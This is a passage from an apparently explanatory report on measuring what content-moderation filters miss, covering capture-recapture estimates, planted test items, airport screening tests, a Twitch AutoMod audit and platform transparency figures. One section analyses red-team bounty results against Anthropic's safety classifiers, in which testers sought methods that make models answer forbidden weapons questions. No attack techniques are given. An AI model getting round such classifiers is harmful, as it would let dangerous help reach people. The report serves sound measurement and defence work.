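The error comes from assuming that users report missed items at the same rate as caught ones. Users reported 900 of the 6,000 caught items, or 15%, so Lincoln–Petersen divides the 100 reported misses by 0.15 and estimates 667 misses in total. But users reported only 2.5% of the misses. The 95% interval for the total number of items, about 6,540 to 6,790, does not reflect this error. It is narrower than the interval around the correct estimate because a larger overlap makes the calculation more precise.

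This can happen even if neither channel influences the other. In *A Capture-Recapture Approach for Estimation of Detection Probabilities in Aerial Surveys*, Maxim, Harrington and Kennedy give the example of a photograph with 100 objects, where any observer would notice 40 and have an even chance of noticing each of the other 60. An observer finds about 70 objects. Because 40 of those (57%) are obvious, a second observer is more likely to find an object from that group of 70 than one picked at random from the photograph. The two observers would have about 55 finds in common, and Lincoln–Petersen would give a total of 89.

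The bias arises when the same items are easy for both channels to catch. Differences that affect only one channel don't cause it. Users are much more likely to report a post with a million views than one with ten, but if the filter catches both kinds equally often, the expected overlap is still 600.

Analysts can sometimes remove the bias by estimating different groups of items separately. Suppose half of the service's 10,000 harmful items are in English, where the filter catches 80% and users report 16%. In the other languages, the filter catches 40% and users report 4%. The lists still contain 6,000 and 1,000 items, with 720 in common, and the combined estimate is 8,333. Separate estimates give 5,000 for each group and the correct total of 10,000. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, warn that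 dividing the data by many characteristics leaves too few cases in each group. Another problem in moderation is that services record a post's language but not how blatant it is.

### Dates, matches and false alarms

Besides independence and equal chances of capture, Dulce Rubio and colleagues list two assumptions behind Lincoln–Petersen. The population must be closed, meaning it stays the same between the two captures, and the lists must be matched without error.

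New posts appear all the time, so the service has to define the population as the posts made in a given month and then wait for late reports. If 200 of the 1,000 reports concern older posts, they can't match anything on this month's filter list, so the overlap falls to 480 and the estimate rises to 12,500.

Failed matches also make the estimate too high. If the service overlooks 60 of the 600 matches, it estimates 11,111 harmful items. Post identifiers make matching easier than it is with patients or refugees, but the service may still miss a match when a user reports an account or a whole conversation and the filter has flagged only one message.

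Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that matching is not always necessary. They consider two inspectors who count the defects in many products without recording where each defect is. The first inspector's recall equals the covariance between the two sets of counts, divided by the second inspector's average count. A moderation service could try this with the number of flags and reports for each account. However, the formula assumes that the number of defects per product follows a Poisson distribution. Some accounts post far more harmful content than others, which would increase the covariance and make the formula overestimate both channels' recall.

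Lincoln–Petersen also requires lists without false alarms. The hypothetical filter flags 8,000 items, and users might make 3,000 reports, of which moderators confirm 1,000. If the two unchecked lists shared only the 600 harmful items, the estimate would be 40,000. Having moderators check both lists solves this problem as long as they apply the same policy to each. Harmful items that they wrongly judge harmless are left out of the estimate.

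### Filters that block before publication

Users can't report content they never saw, so if a filter blocks everything it flags before publication, no item will be both flagged and reported. At the invented service, users would report about 400 of the 4,000 misses and none of the 6,000 blocked items. Lincoln–Petersen would then give an infinite total, and Chapman's formula would give about 2.4 million.

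Fast removal after publication causes a milder version of the same error. If users have time to report only 200 of the 600 caught items they would otherwise have reported, the lists contain 6,000 and 600 items, with 200 in common, and the estimate is 18,000.

Quality engineers call this arrangement *serial inspection*. Gadrich and Katriel describe it as one inspector removing the defects he finds before a second inspector looks. If the inspectors find n₁ and n₂ defects, and each finds the same share of the defects in front of him, the total is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). For the filter's 6,000 items and the users' 400, this gives 6,429. The estimate is far too low because the filter finds 60% of the harmful items it examines, while users report only 10% of those it misses.

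A service can restore the overlap by logging the filter's verdicts without acting on them. Suppose it does this for a random 5% of its traffic, which contains about 500 harmful items. The filter flags 300 of them, users report 50, and about 30 are both flagged and reported. Chapman's formula then gives an estimate of 194 misses in this traffic, with a margin of about 100 either way. The margin is wide, and the experiment leaves 300 detected harmful items online long enough for users to report them. A company might accept this for spam, but hardly for terrorist videos or images of child abuse. Testing a new filter this way before launch does less damage because the old filter keeps working, but the result then covers only the content that the old filter lets through.

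### Harm that nobody reports

Some content never appears on a list of user reports because its audience wants it. Buyers don't report advertisements for illegal drugs, and members of an extremist group don't report its propaganda. Someone who asks a chatbot for instructions to make a weapon is usually the only person who sees the answer.

Suppose 3,000 of the invented service's 10,000 harmful items are of this kind, and the filter catches only 400 of them. It catches 5,600 of the other 7,000, or 80%. Users' 1,000 reports all concern those 7,000, so about 800 of the reported items are also caught by the filter. The service therefore estimates a recall of 80% and a total of 7,500 harmful items, when the true figures are 60% and 10,000. The estimate would be unbiased if the filter caught wanted and unwanted content at the same rate, but user reports can't show whether it does. Facebook (2019)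 acknowledged that people sometimes see harmful material more because nobody detects or reports it than because removal is slow.

Repeat reports offer some information about unreported items. *Chao's lower bound* uses f₁, the number of items reported exactly once, and f₂, the number reported exactly twice. If every harmful item attracted reports at the same average rate, the number of items with no reports would be about

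f₁² / (2 × f₂)

The formula gives a lower bound because the expected number of unreported items is higher than its result if some items attract fewer reports than others. Suppose that 920 of the 1,000 reported items had one report, 60 had two and 20 had more. The lower bound is then about 7,050 unreported items, or 8,050 harmful items in total, so the filter missed at least 2,050. Because so few items were reported twice, the bound has a margin of error of about 2,000 in either direction.

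The bound assumes that people report independently of one another. It also fails if moderators remove items after the first report, because few items then receive a second one. That makes f₂ too small and can push the lower bound above the true number.

Pihur (2022), in *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets*, applies a related idea to Snapchat, where he worked. He uses the number of reports against each reported offender to estimate how many offenders nobody has reported. The model assumes that the number of people each offender targets follows a power law, in which most offenders have few targets and a handful have very many. It also assumes that each target reports the offender with the same average probability, p. Pihur fits the power law and p to the observed report counts, calculates the share of offenders with no reports, and scales up the number of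 reported offenders to include them.

In simulations, the estimates were close to the truth except when p was as low as 1%, where they varied a lot. But the simulated data followed the model's assumptions, and Pihur published no totals for Snapchat. He notes that report counts can't determine the result without an assumption about how targets are distributed. The model would also undercount drug dealers, because their customers have little reason to report them.

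According to the National Academies, Espenshade estimated the number of unauthorised border crossers from how often the authorities arrested the same people again. He assumed that people keep trying until they succeed and that their chance of success never changes. An AI company could make a similar estimate from users who retry after the filter blocks a request, but many users would give up or learn to rephrase it.

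### Three lists and the term that no data can identify

A third list can show whether the first two depend on each other. Suppose outside researchers find 1,000 harmful items at the invented service, in the case where the filter and users are both more likely to catch blatant content. The table shows how many items are on each combination of lists.

| | On the researchers' list | Not on the researchers' list |
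|---|---|---|
| Filter and users | 90 | 810 |
| Filter only | 510 | 4,590 |
| Users only | 10 | 90 |
| Neither | 390 | unknown |

Within the researchers' list, the service can see how many items both the filter and the users missed. Users reported 90 of the 600 items that the filter caught, but only 10 of the 400 that it missed. The odds of a report were about 6.9 times as high for caught items. If the same odds ratio holds for items the researchers did not find, the unknown number is

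6.9 × 4,590 × 90 / 810 = about 3,510

The three lists contain 6,490 different items, so the total is 10,000 and the filter missed 4,000.

This calculation is the simplest case of a *log-linear model*, which *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) writes out for three lists. Each b is 1 if an item is on that list and 0 if it is not, and the expected number of items in each combination is

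log(expected number) = α₀ + α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + α₃b₃ + α₄b₁b₂ + α₅b₁b₃ + α₆b₂b₃ + α₇b₁b₂b₃

The terms α₄ to α₆ measure the dependence between pairs of lists. The last term, α₇, measures how much the dependence between two lists changes with membership of the third. The model has eight unknown terms but only seven observed counts, so analysts usually set α₇ to zero. No amount of data can test that choice, because the test would need the number of items that appear on none of the lists.

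If the odds ratio outside the researchers' list were half as large, there would be about 8,250 harmful items in total and the filter's recall would be 73%. If it were twice as large, there would be about 13,500 and recall would be 44%. Both possibilities fit the seven observed numbers perfectly. The model's total would also omit the slang items from the previous section, which no channel recognises, without making the fit any worse.

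Maxim and colleagues give an example with illustrative data for three people who interpret aerial photographs. The observers found 60, 89 and 109 objects, or 124 different ones in total. Lincoln–Petersen estimates a total of 111 from the first two observers, which is below the 124 already found. If the observers detected objects independently, all three would be expected to find 37 objects in common, but they found 47. Maxim and colleagues therefore assume that 35 objects were obvious to everyone, which gives a total of 131. The log-linear model with α₇ set to zero gives about 436 for the same data. This estimate is very unstable because the formula divides by the number of objects that the first two observers found and the third missed, and there was only one.

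Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, found a similar gap in real data on civilian deaths in the Kosovo war. Four organisations had recorded 4,400 deaths between them. The estimated total was 9,691 when two of the lists were assumed to be independent, and 16,941 (95% interval 5,304 to 28,579) when the highest-order term was set to zero. With four lists, the second assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and few people could say whether it is plausible. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) makes the same point about using more than three lists. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers should not publish an estimate if they can't justify an assumption for their data.

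A *sensitivity analysis* shows how the estimate changes when the lists are not assumed to be independent. In the Kosovo data, the estimate rose from 9,691 deaths, assuming two independent lists, to 12,942, assuming the odds of appearing on one list were 30% lower for deaths missing from the other. For the invented service with an overlap of 900, the analyst can vary the assumption about how much more often users report caught items than missed ones.

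| Reporting rate for caught items, relative to misses | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 667 | 90% |
| 3 times as high | 2,000 | 75% |
| 6 times as high (correct) | 4,000 | 60% |
| 10 times as high | 6,667 | 47% |

To choose a row, the service needs to know how often users report misses, which it can learn only from a sample of misses found some other way. A random audit could supply that sample, but it would also estimate the number of misses directly.

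### Making one list a random sample

The lists are independent by design if one of them comes from a random sample of all items, because random selection does not depend on what the filter did. The other list does not have to be representative. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) describes random sampling as the only sure way to make the lists independent. Epidemiologists call the random sample an *anchor stream*.

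*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) covers settings where the first list records only positive results, much like a filter's list of confirmed harmful items. In its example, a cancer registry already receives reports of recurrences, and staff also review the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. The estimate adds the cases on the first list to a scaled-up count of the cases that only the random sample found.

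A random sample of 240,000 of the invented service's 10,000,000 items would contain about 240 harmful ones. The filter would have caught about 144 of them and missed about 96.

| Method | Estimated harmful items | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 10,000 | ± 1,250 |
| Chapman's formula with both lists | 9,973 | ± 1,010 |
| Anchor-stream estimate | 10,000 | ± 790 |

The anchor-stream estimate is the most precise because it treats the filter's 6,000 confirmed items as known and uses the sample only to estimate the rest. The sample covers 2.4% of all items, so the estimate is 6,000 + 96 / 0.024 = 10,000. This method is essentially the human audit of passed items described earlier and needs just as many labels.

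*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the design to first lists that contain false alarms. The random sample is then also used to estimate what share of the listed items are real cases. At the invented service, the sample would include about 192 of the 8,000 flagged items, and 144 of those would be harmful. Applying that 75% to all 8,000 gives an estimated 6,000 correct flags.

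Ge and colleagues also show that analysts can merge several lists into one before comparing the result with the random sample, however strongly those lists depend on each other. The service could therefore add user reports to the filter's list even if both favour blatant content. However, adding 400 reported misses to the known items would narrow the margin only from 790 to about 750.

The random sample must not influence the other list. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after the other list closes, as census offices do when they survey households again after a census. A moderation service could sample from its log at the end of the month and hide the filter's outputs from the labellers. Labellers who saw them might agree with the filter too readily, which would make the two lists dependent.

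### Use in content moderation

Capture-recapture is common in other kinds of inspection. Gadrich and Katriel describe it as widely used in software testing. No platform or AI company appears to have published an estimate of what its filter misses based on two overlapping lists. Pihur's model is the closest published example, but it uses a single list and estimates the number of offenders.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, reject capture-recapture in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. They consider using it to estimate the number of wrongful removals from two lists of errors, one found by auditors and the other through appeals. They argue that obvious mistakes are more likely to appear on both lists and that the estimate would be too unstable to use.

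The objection applies fully to appeals and user reports, but only partly to a random audit. Random selection gives obvious and subtle mistakes the same chance of entering the audit. The two lists can still depend on each other if auditors overlook subtle mistakes, so the problem's severity depends on label quality. The concern about instability is harder to answer, because an audit of ordinary size may contain very few errors that also appear in appeals.

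Agarwal and colleagues prefer to use the records to set an upper limit on recall, as a search for missed items does. Each confirmed report of an item the filter passed is a known miss, even if the reports are unrepresentative. In their hypothetical example, a platform has made a million removals and confirmed 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct, its recall is at most 87.7%, so a claim of 95% would be false. The limit will be too low unless the calculation includes correct removals by every team and system whose work the recall figure covers. The calculation must also allow for reported items that became violations only after a policy change.

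At the invented service with an overlap of 900, users have reported 100 misses, so the filter's recall is at most 98%. The true recall is 60%, so this bound is correct but loose. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from the same reports is 90%, with an interval that excludes the true value.

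## Planted test items and red-team tests

Capture-recapture depends on which harmful items users report. A service can avoid this dependence by sending known harmful items to its filter and counting how many get through. Testers call these items *seeds*.

Suppose the invented service writes 500 messages that clearly break its policy and posts them from test accounts amid normal traffic. The filter catches 425 and misses 75, a miss rate of 15%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 18%. The service then assumes that the filter also catches 85% of real harmful items. Excluding the test messages, the filter caught 6,000 harmful items, so the service estimates a total of 6,000 / 0.85, or about 7,060. That implies about 1,060 missed items, but the filter actually missed 4,000.

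Writing 500 seeds takes far less work than labelling 240,000 passed items, and the number of seeds needed does not grow as harm becomes rarer. Seeds sent through the live system also test everything around the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building safety classifiers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that infrastructure bugs could let harmful exchanges through however good the classifier was.

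### Seeds that are easier to catch than real harm

The estimate of 1,060 is too low because the seeds do not represent all the harmful content. Staff tend to write seeds that resemble the violations they have seen, most of which the filter caught. Suppose half of the service's harmful items are like the seeds, and the other half are a new kind that the filter misses much more often.

| | Like the seeds | New kind | Total |
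|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Caught | 4,250 | 1,750 | 6,000 |
| Missed | 750 | 3,250 | 4,000 |
| Miss rate | 15% | 65% | 40% |

The seeds accurately measure the miss rate for content like themselves, but not for the new kind. The interval of 12% to 18% reflects only the chance error from using 500 seeds rather than more of the same kind. Using 50,000 such seeds would narrow it to between 14.7% and 15.3%, but the true miss rate would still be 40%.

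The service can correct the estimate by writing seeds of both kinds and *reweighting* the results. If w_k is the share of all harmful items that belong to kind k, and m_k is the miss rate for seeds of that kind, then

miss rate = Σ w_k × m_k

which here is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 65% = 40%. The shares must describe all harmful items, including the ones the filter missed. Only 29% of the 6,000 caught items are of the new kind, and using that share would give a miss rate of 30%. If staff can sort the caught items by kind, they can avoid this error by scaling up each kind separately. Both 4,250 / 0.85 and 1,750 / 0.35 give 5,000.

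Both calculations work only if someone knows that the new kind exists and writes seeds that are as hard to catch as the real items. Scaling up also fails for content that the filter never catches. In the earlier example of 3,000 items with unfamiliar slang, the filter would catch neither the real items nor the seeds, so the estimate would be 0 / 0, which is undefined.

Ideal seeds would be a random sample of all harmful items before filtering. But finding 500 of them would take about 500,000 labels, and the service could use those labels to measure the miss rate directly. It could still reuse the 500 items to test later versions of the filter, at least until the content changed.

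### Planted errors in software

Software engineers used seeding in the 1970s to estimate how many errors remained in a program. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills. Someone adds known errors to a program, and a debugger who does not know which ones they are searches for errors. In the report's example, a program has 80 original errors and 20 seeded ones. The debugger finds 25 errors, including 6 of the 20 seeds. Dividing 25 by 6/20 gives an estimate of about 83 errors in total, of which about 63 are original. If the debugger had found five seeds among the 25 errors, the estimate of original errors would have been exactly 80.

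This calculation assumes that the seeded and original errors are equally hard to find. The report warns that if some errors are inherently harder, the estimate may cover only the easier ones. One of its remedies is to plant seeds with the same mix of difficulty as the original errors. In an example with 1,900 original errors, 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, and so are the 100 seeds. The debugger finds 580 errors, none of them hard. Of these, 29 are seeds, which still gives the correct total of 2,000 errors, including the seeds. If all 100 seeds had been easy, the same debugger's results would have given an estimate of about 1,380 original errors. But people who want an estimate rarely know the proportions in advance, as this remedy requires.

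Seeds can be unrealistic even when people try to make them realistic. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied seven programs with faults that engineers had planted by hand and tried to make as realistic as possible, and one European Space Agency program with 38 real faults. As a common standard of comparison, they also generated faults automatically in all eight programs through small changes such as deleting a statement. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each program and recorded which faults each set detected. The automatically generated faults were about as hard to detect as the real ones, but the hand-planted faults were harder.

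Seeds can therefore also make a detector look worse than it is. The evidence for this bias is limited, since only one of the programs had real faults. Tests of content filters could be biased either way, depending on whether seed writers copy familiar violations or try to be clever.

### False threats in airport luggage

Airports around the world use seeding to test luggage screeners. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray system adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. Real bombs are so rare that airports could hardly measure detection without these tests. The added images also help keep screeners attentive.

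For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these pictures. According to the ratings, 24% contained artifacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a weapon where no terrorist would hide it. About a third had at least one of these problems. The problems affected 65% of the pictures with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

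Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that this probably overstates how well the screeners would detect real threats, because unrealistic pictures are generally easier to spot. The researchers still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. Comparing two filters on the same seeds is riskier, because an update can improve a filter's results on familiar content and worsen them on content the seeds don't include.

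The detection rate also depends on who selects the pictures. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses screeners' results to adjust its image library, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress. The agency might replace a threat that nearly everyone detects with a harder one, and it might re-examine one that people often miss in case it is unrealistically difficult. This is sensible for training, but the miss rate then partly reflects how hard the agency wants the test to be. The national results were also incomplete, because nearly 14% of airports submitted none in fiscal year 2013.

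TSA also sends undercover testers through checkpoints with prohibited items. A contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, and at most of those airports screeners did worse than when local staff ran the same type of test. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports told GAO that they had trouble finding anonymous testers. In *Aviation Security*, Senate testimony on the same findings, Grover (2016) said TSA's own results had "likely overstated" performance. Tests of content filters can mislead for a similar reason. If the invented service posts its seeds from new accounts, and its filter treats new accounts as suspicious, the filter will catch more of the seeds than of identical posts from established users.

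Good Morning America reported that in other undercover tests, teams from the Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, got weapons or explosive materials past screeners 95% of the time. By comparison, screeners at the European airport missed only 12% of projected threats. The two figures come from different places and tests, and neither is an estimate of the share of real weapons that get through. Undercover teams can exploit weaknesses anywhere in the checkpoint, while projected images test only how well a screener reads an X-ray. Undercover results also depend on the choice of scenarios. HSToday, a security trade publication, reported that one TSA office had chosen its scenarios largely by professional judgement, so the agency had limited assurance that they matched the most likely threats.

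### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Outside researchers can also plant test items if a platform lets them do so without exposing other users. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, a tool that screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They created streams that only they could see and used automated accounts to post over 107,000 comments from four research datasets, which contain both hateful and harmless text. Separate programs recorded which comments appeared in the chat and which AutoMod held back. The researchers set all the filters for discrimination and slurs to their strictest level.

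| Dataset | Source of the hateful comments | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | People trying to write text that fools hate-speech classifiers | 59% |
| SBIC | Social media posts that all annotators found offensive | 81% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate written by the language model GPT-3 | 93% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter posts from hate communities and their followers | 94% |
| All four | | 78% |

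The miss rates differ mainly because some datasets contain more explicit language. AutoMod missed over 90% of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation. A language model checked the missed comments from the other three datasets and found no swear words in 89.8% of them. When Shukla and colleagues replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 missed comments, AutoMod caught all 110. DynaHate has the lowest miss rate even though its writers were trying to fool classifiers. They were targeting classifiers other than AutoMod, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that the dataset contains many swear words.

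The rule for labelling seeds also affects the result. For SBIC, the 81% covers only posts that every annotator called offensive. When Shukla and colleagues included posts that annotators disagreed on, AutoMod missed a larger share.

The overall miss rate of 78% depends on how many comments each dataset supplied. Judging by the dataset sizes, about 42% of the hateful comments came from DynaHate and 38% from ToxiGen. Weighting all four datasets equally would raise the miss rate to 82%, and other weights could produce any figure from 59% to 94%. None of the datasets comes from Twitch chat, so to estimate the miss rate for real hate on Twitch, the researchers would need to know how often hateful chat messages resemble each dataset. If most of the hate there consists of slurs, AutoMod could catch most of it even with the miss rates in the table. The audit does provide strong evidence that AutoMod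 misses most implicit hate of the kinds tested.

The figures also include blocking that AutoMod didn't do. Some comments, most of them containing slurs, disappeared before AutoMod could process them, probably because Twitch blocks certain words across the whole site. Shukla and colleagues counted these as caught. The test also measured false alarms, and Twitch blocked about 16% of the harmless comments.

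### What red-team tests measure

Red-team testers search for failures and change their approach whenever the filter stops them, whereas the items in a seeding test are fixed in advance. A red-team result therefore measures how much effort it takes to find a failure.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers received eight forbidden questions and could earn up to $35,000 for a single method that made a model answer them. The researchers counted a method as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

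The oldest system checked requests and responses separately. The next, the exchange classifier, checked each response together with its request. The two-stage system saved money by sending only suspicious exchanges to its more accurate classifier. The production system replaced the first stage with a very low-compute check of the model's internal activity.

If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a *Poisson distribution*. With 13 vulnerabilities found, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the expected count that would give a 2.5% chance of finding 13 or more, and the upper limit is the expected count that would give a 2.5% chance of finding 13 or fewer. These limits are 6.9 and 22.2. Dividing them by 0.695 million queries gives about 10 to 32 vulnerabilities per million queries.

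| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The intervals overlap so much that none of the differences between individual systems is well supported. The oldest system had about 2.1 times as many vulnerabilities per query as the exchange classifier, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 19. The two-stage system was tested more, so its comparison with the oldest system is more informative, but if the two were equally robust, the two-stage system would still account for five or fewer of their combined 18 vulnerabilities about 11% of the time.

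Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, they would account for eight or fewer of the 21 vulnerabilities about 4.5% of the time. This is the best evidence of progress and suggests an improvement, although combining the systems after seeing the results weakens it. The counts are far too small to rank the newer systems against each other.

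These intervals understate the real uncertainty. One tester may send thousands of related queries while developing a single method, so the queries are not independent trials. The test conditions also differed between systems. The classifiers protected different models, and for the last two systems the company replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers practice questions with the marking criteria. The query totals include only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which was meant to exclude people who were not really red-teaming. A stricter classifier would push more users over that threshold and so lower its vulnerability rate.

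Measuring effort in hours leaves the same uncertainty. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. The Poisson interval runs from one vulnerability per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. Results also depend on who does the testing. No paid tester found a method that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked universally, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

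None of these rates is a miss rate for ordinary traffic. Dividing the 13 vulnerabilities by the 695,000 queries gives about 0.002%, but not all the queries were harmful, since testers also send harmless trial messages. One vulnerability can also let many harmful exchanges past the filter. A method that produced detailed answers to only five of the questions would not count as a vulnerability, even though the filter would have missed at least five harmful exchanges. Most ordinary users will try less hard than paid experts, but someone who copies a published method needs little skill.

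Cunningham and colleagues ran the production classifier on real traffic in December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, meaning it scored exchanges without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Like any flag rate, this figure excludes the harmful exchanges that the classifier missed, so it does not give the miss rate.

Red-teaming is more useful for finding what the seeds leave out. If a red team at the invented service found the new kind of harm, staff could write seeds of that kind and learn that the filter misses 65% of them. They would still need to find out how common that harm is in real traffic.

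### Legal limits, harm and leaked seeds

Some material is illegal or too dangerous to plant. In many countries it is a crime to possess or send images of child sexual abuse, even for a test. A service can instead add the digital fingerprint of a harmless picture to its database of banned images and then upload that picture. This checks whether the matching system works, but not whether a classifier would recognise a new abusive image.

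Outside auditors face further obstacles. Shukla and colleagues broke Twitch's terms of service by posting hateful comments, and relied on a US court case that they say protects such research. Twitch repeatedly banned their automated accounts, possibly because it suspected fraud, so they had to create about 30 developer accounts to finish the audit.

A planted item that the filter misses could harm people who see it. The Twitch researchers avoided this by using closed streams, but a closed test cannot show whether users would have reported the missed comments. In a chatbot test, no other user sees the exchange, but if the filter misses a request for weapon instructions, the model may produce real ones, which the company must then keep secure.

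Seeds that the filter flags can also burden moderators. At the invented service, the 425 flagged seeds would lengthen the monthly review queue by about 5%, and moderators would have to read more abuse. The service could remove the seeds before review, but then it would not learn whether moderators judge them correctly.

Seeds can leak into a filter's training data through moderators' decisions. Suppose the invented service retrains its filter on the 500 seeds, and the new version catches all of them but no more real harmful content than before. The measured miss rate would fall from 15% to zero while the real rate stayed at 40%. To prevent this, the service has to keep seeds out of the training data and replace them regularly.

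Cunningham and colleagues took such a precaution when they tested classifiers on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges. They used only exchanges from testers whose work had never entered the training data, which matters because one person's attempts often resemble each other. However, when they combined pairs of classifiers, they used the same test exchanges to choose each classifier's weight. This makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new exchanges, although equal weights worked nearly as well for the best pair.

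Public datasets are especially vulnerable to leaks because any developer can train on them. A low miss rate on one may therefore reflect memorised examples, but training on the test comments cannot easily explain miss rates as high as AutoMod's.

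## What social platforms report about missed content

Outside researchers can rarely run a test like the one on Twitch, so most public evidence about misses comes from the platforms. They publish counts of removals, the share of violations they found before users reported them, and the share of views that went to violating content. Since early 2026, the largest platforms in the EU have also had to publish a recall figure for their automated moderation.

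### Removal counts and proactive rates

Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 10.5 million enforcements against content and accounts on Snapchat in the second half of 2025. The total does not show how much Snap missed, but a sudden change in the number of enforcements can be a sign of earlier misses. Snap launched a new tool for finding terrorism-related user names and increased its other work in this area, and its automated enforcements against terrorism more than doubled in six months. If the amount of such material stayed the same and the extra enforcements were correct, Snap's software had previously found less than half of what it now finds.

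Software found 34% of the violations that Snap acted on, and user reports led to the rest. This proactive rate was 91% for terrorism and only 2% for hate speech. Users may have reported much of the hate speech that the software overlooked, so the 2% does not mean that Snap missed 98% of hate speech. A high proactive rate does not show how much a platform missed either. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% excludes scam advertisements that neither Meta nor its users identified.

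Companies sometimes describe a proactive rate in words that suggest recall. In a blog post, YouTube (2021) wrote that automated systems detected 94% of the violating content on the site, and that the company removed 75% before it reached ten views. YouTube's enforcement report classifies removed videos by how the company first detected them, so the 94% is almost certainly a share of removals.

### Facebook's 97% and the leaked 3% to 5%

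The best-known dispute over these figures began in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made internal documents public. By then, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech had risen to over 97%, from 23.6% when the company first published it. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports that, in these documents, Facebook's researchers estimated the company could act on only about 3% to 5% of hate speech. The internal document that Kissane quotes gives a similar figure, with deletions below 5%.

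Suppose users post 10,000 pieces of hate speech and the company removes 400, of which its software found 388 before any user reported them. The proactive rate is 388 / 400, or 97%, and the share removed is 400 / 10,000, or 4%. If the company had removed 9,000 pieces and its software had found 8,730 of them first, the proactive rate would still be 97%.

Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress and argued that critics were wrong to focus on removals. When Facebook's software flags a post as possible hate speech but with too little certainty to remove it, the company may show the post to fewer people or stop recommending the group it came from. Rosen preferred to judge the company by the prevalence of hate speech, which was about 0.05% of views and had fallen by almost half in three quarters.

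His reply explains how users could see little hate speech even if most of it stayed online. He gave no estimate of his own for the share removed, and the low prevalence does not contradict the leaked estimate. Hate speech could account for five in every 10,000 views because Facebook removes most of it, because people post little of it, or because few people see those posts.

### Prevalence as a share of views

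Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling content views and having people label what was seen, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. YouTube calls its version the *violative view rate*. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the share of views that went to videos that broke its rules, excluding spam. Pinterest also samples views, but it samples risky content more heavily and corrects for this afterwards.

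| Service and content | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Snapchat, all violations | Second half of 2025 | about 0.01% |
| YouTube, all violations except spam | Published April 2021 | 0.16–0.18% |

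The first three values come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). YouTube published its value when it introduced the metric, and that value was over 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017.

These prevalence rates include more than the content that filters miss. Facebook lists four reasons why people see harmful content: the company detected it only after people had seen it, it was waiting for review, a reviewer wrongly left it up, or nobody detected or reported it. A platform with an excellent filter and slow moderators could therefore have the same prevalence as one with a poor filter and fast moderators.

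Prevalence also depends on what people post. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributes the rise to world events. If users post twice as much violent content and the filter's recall stays the same, the filter misses twice as much.

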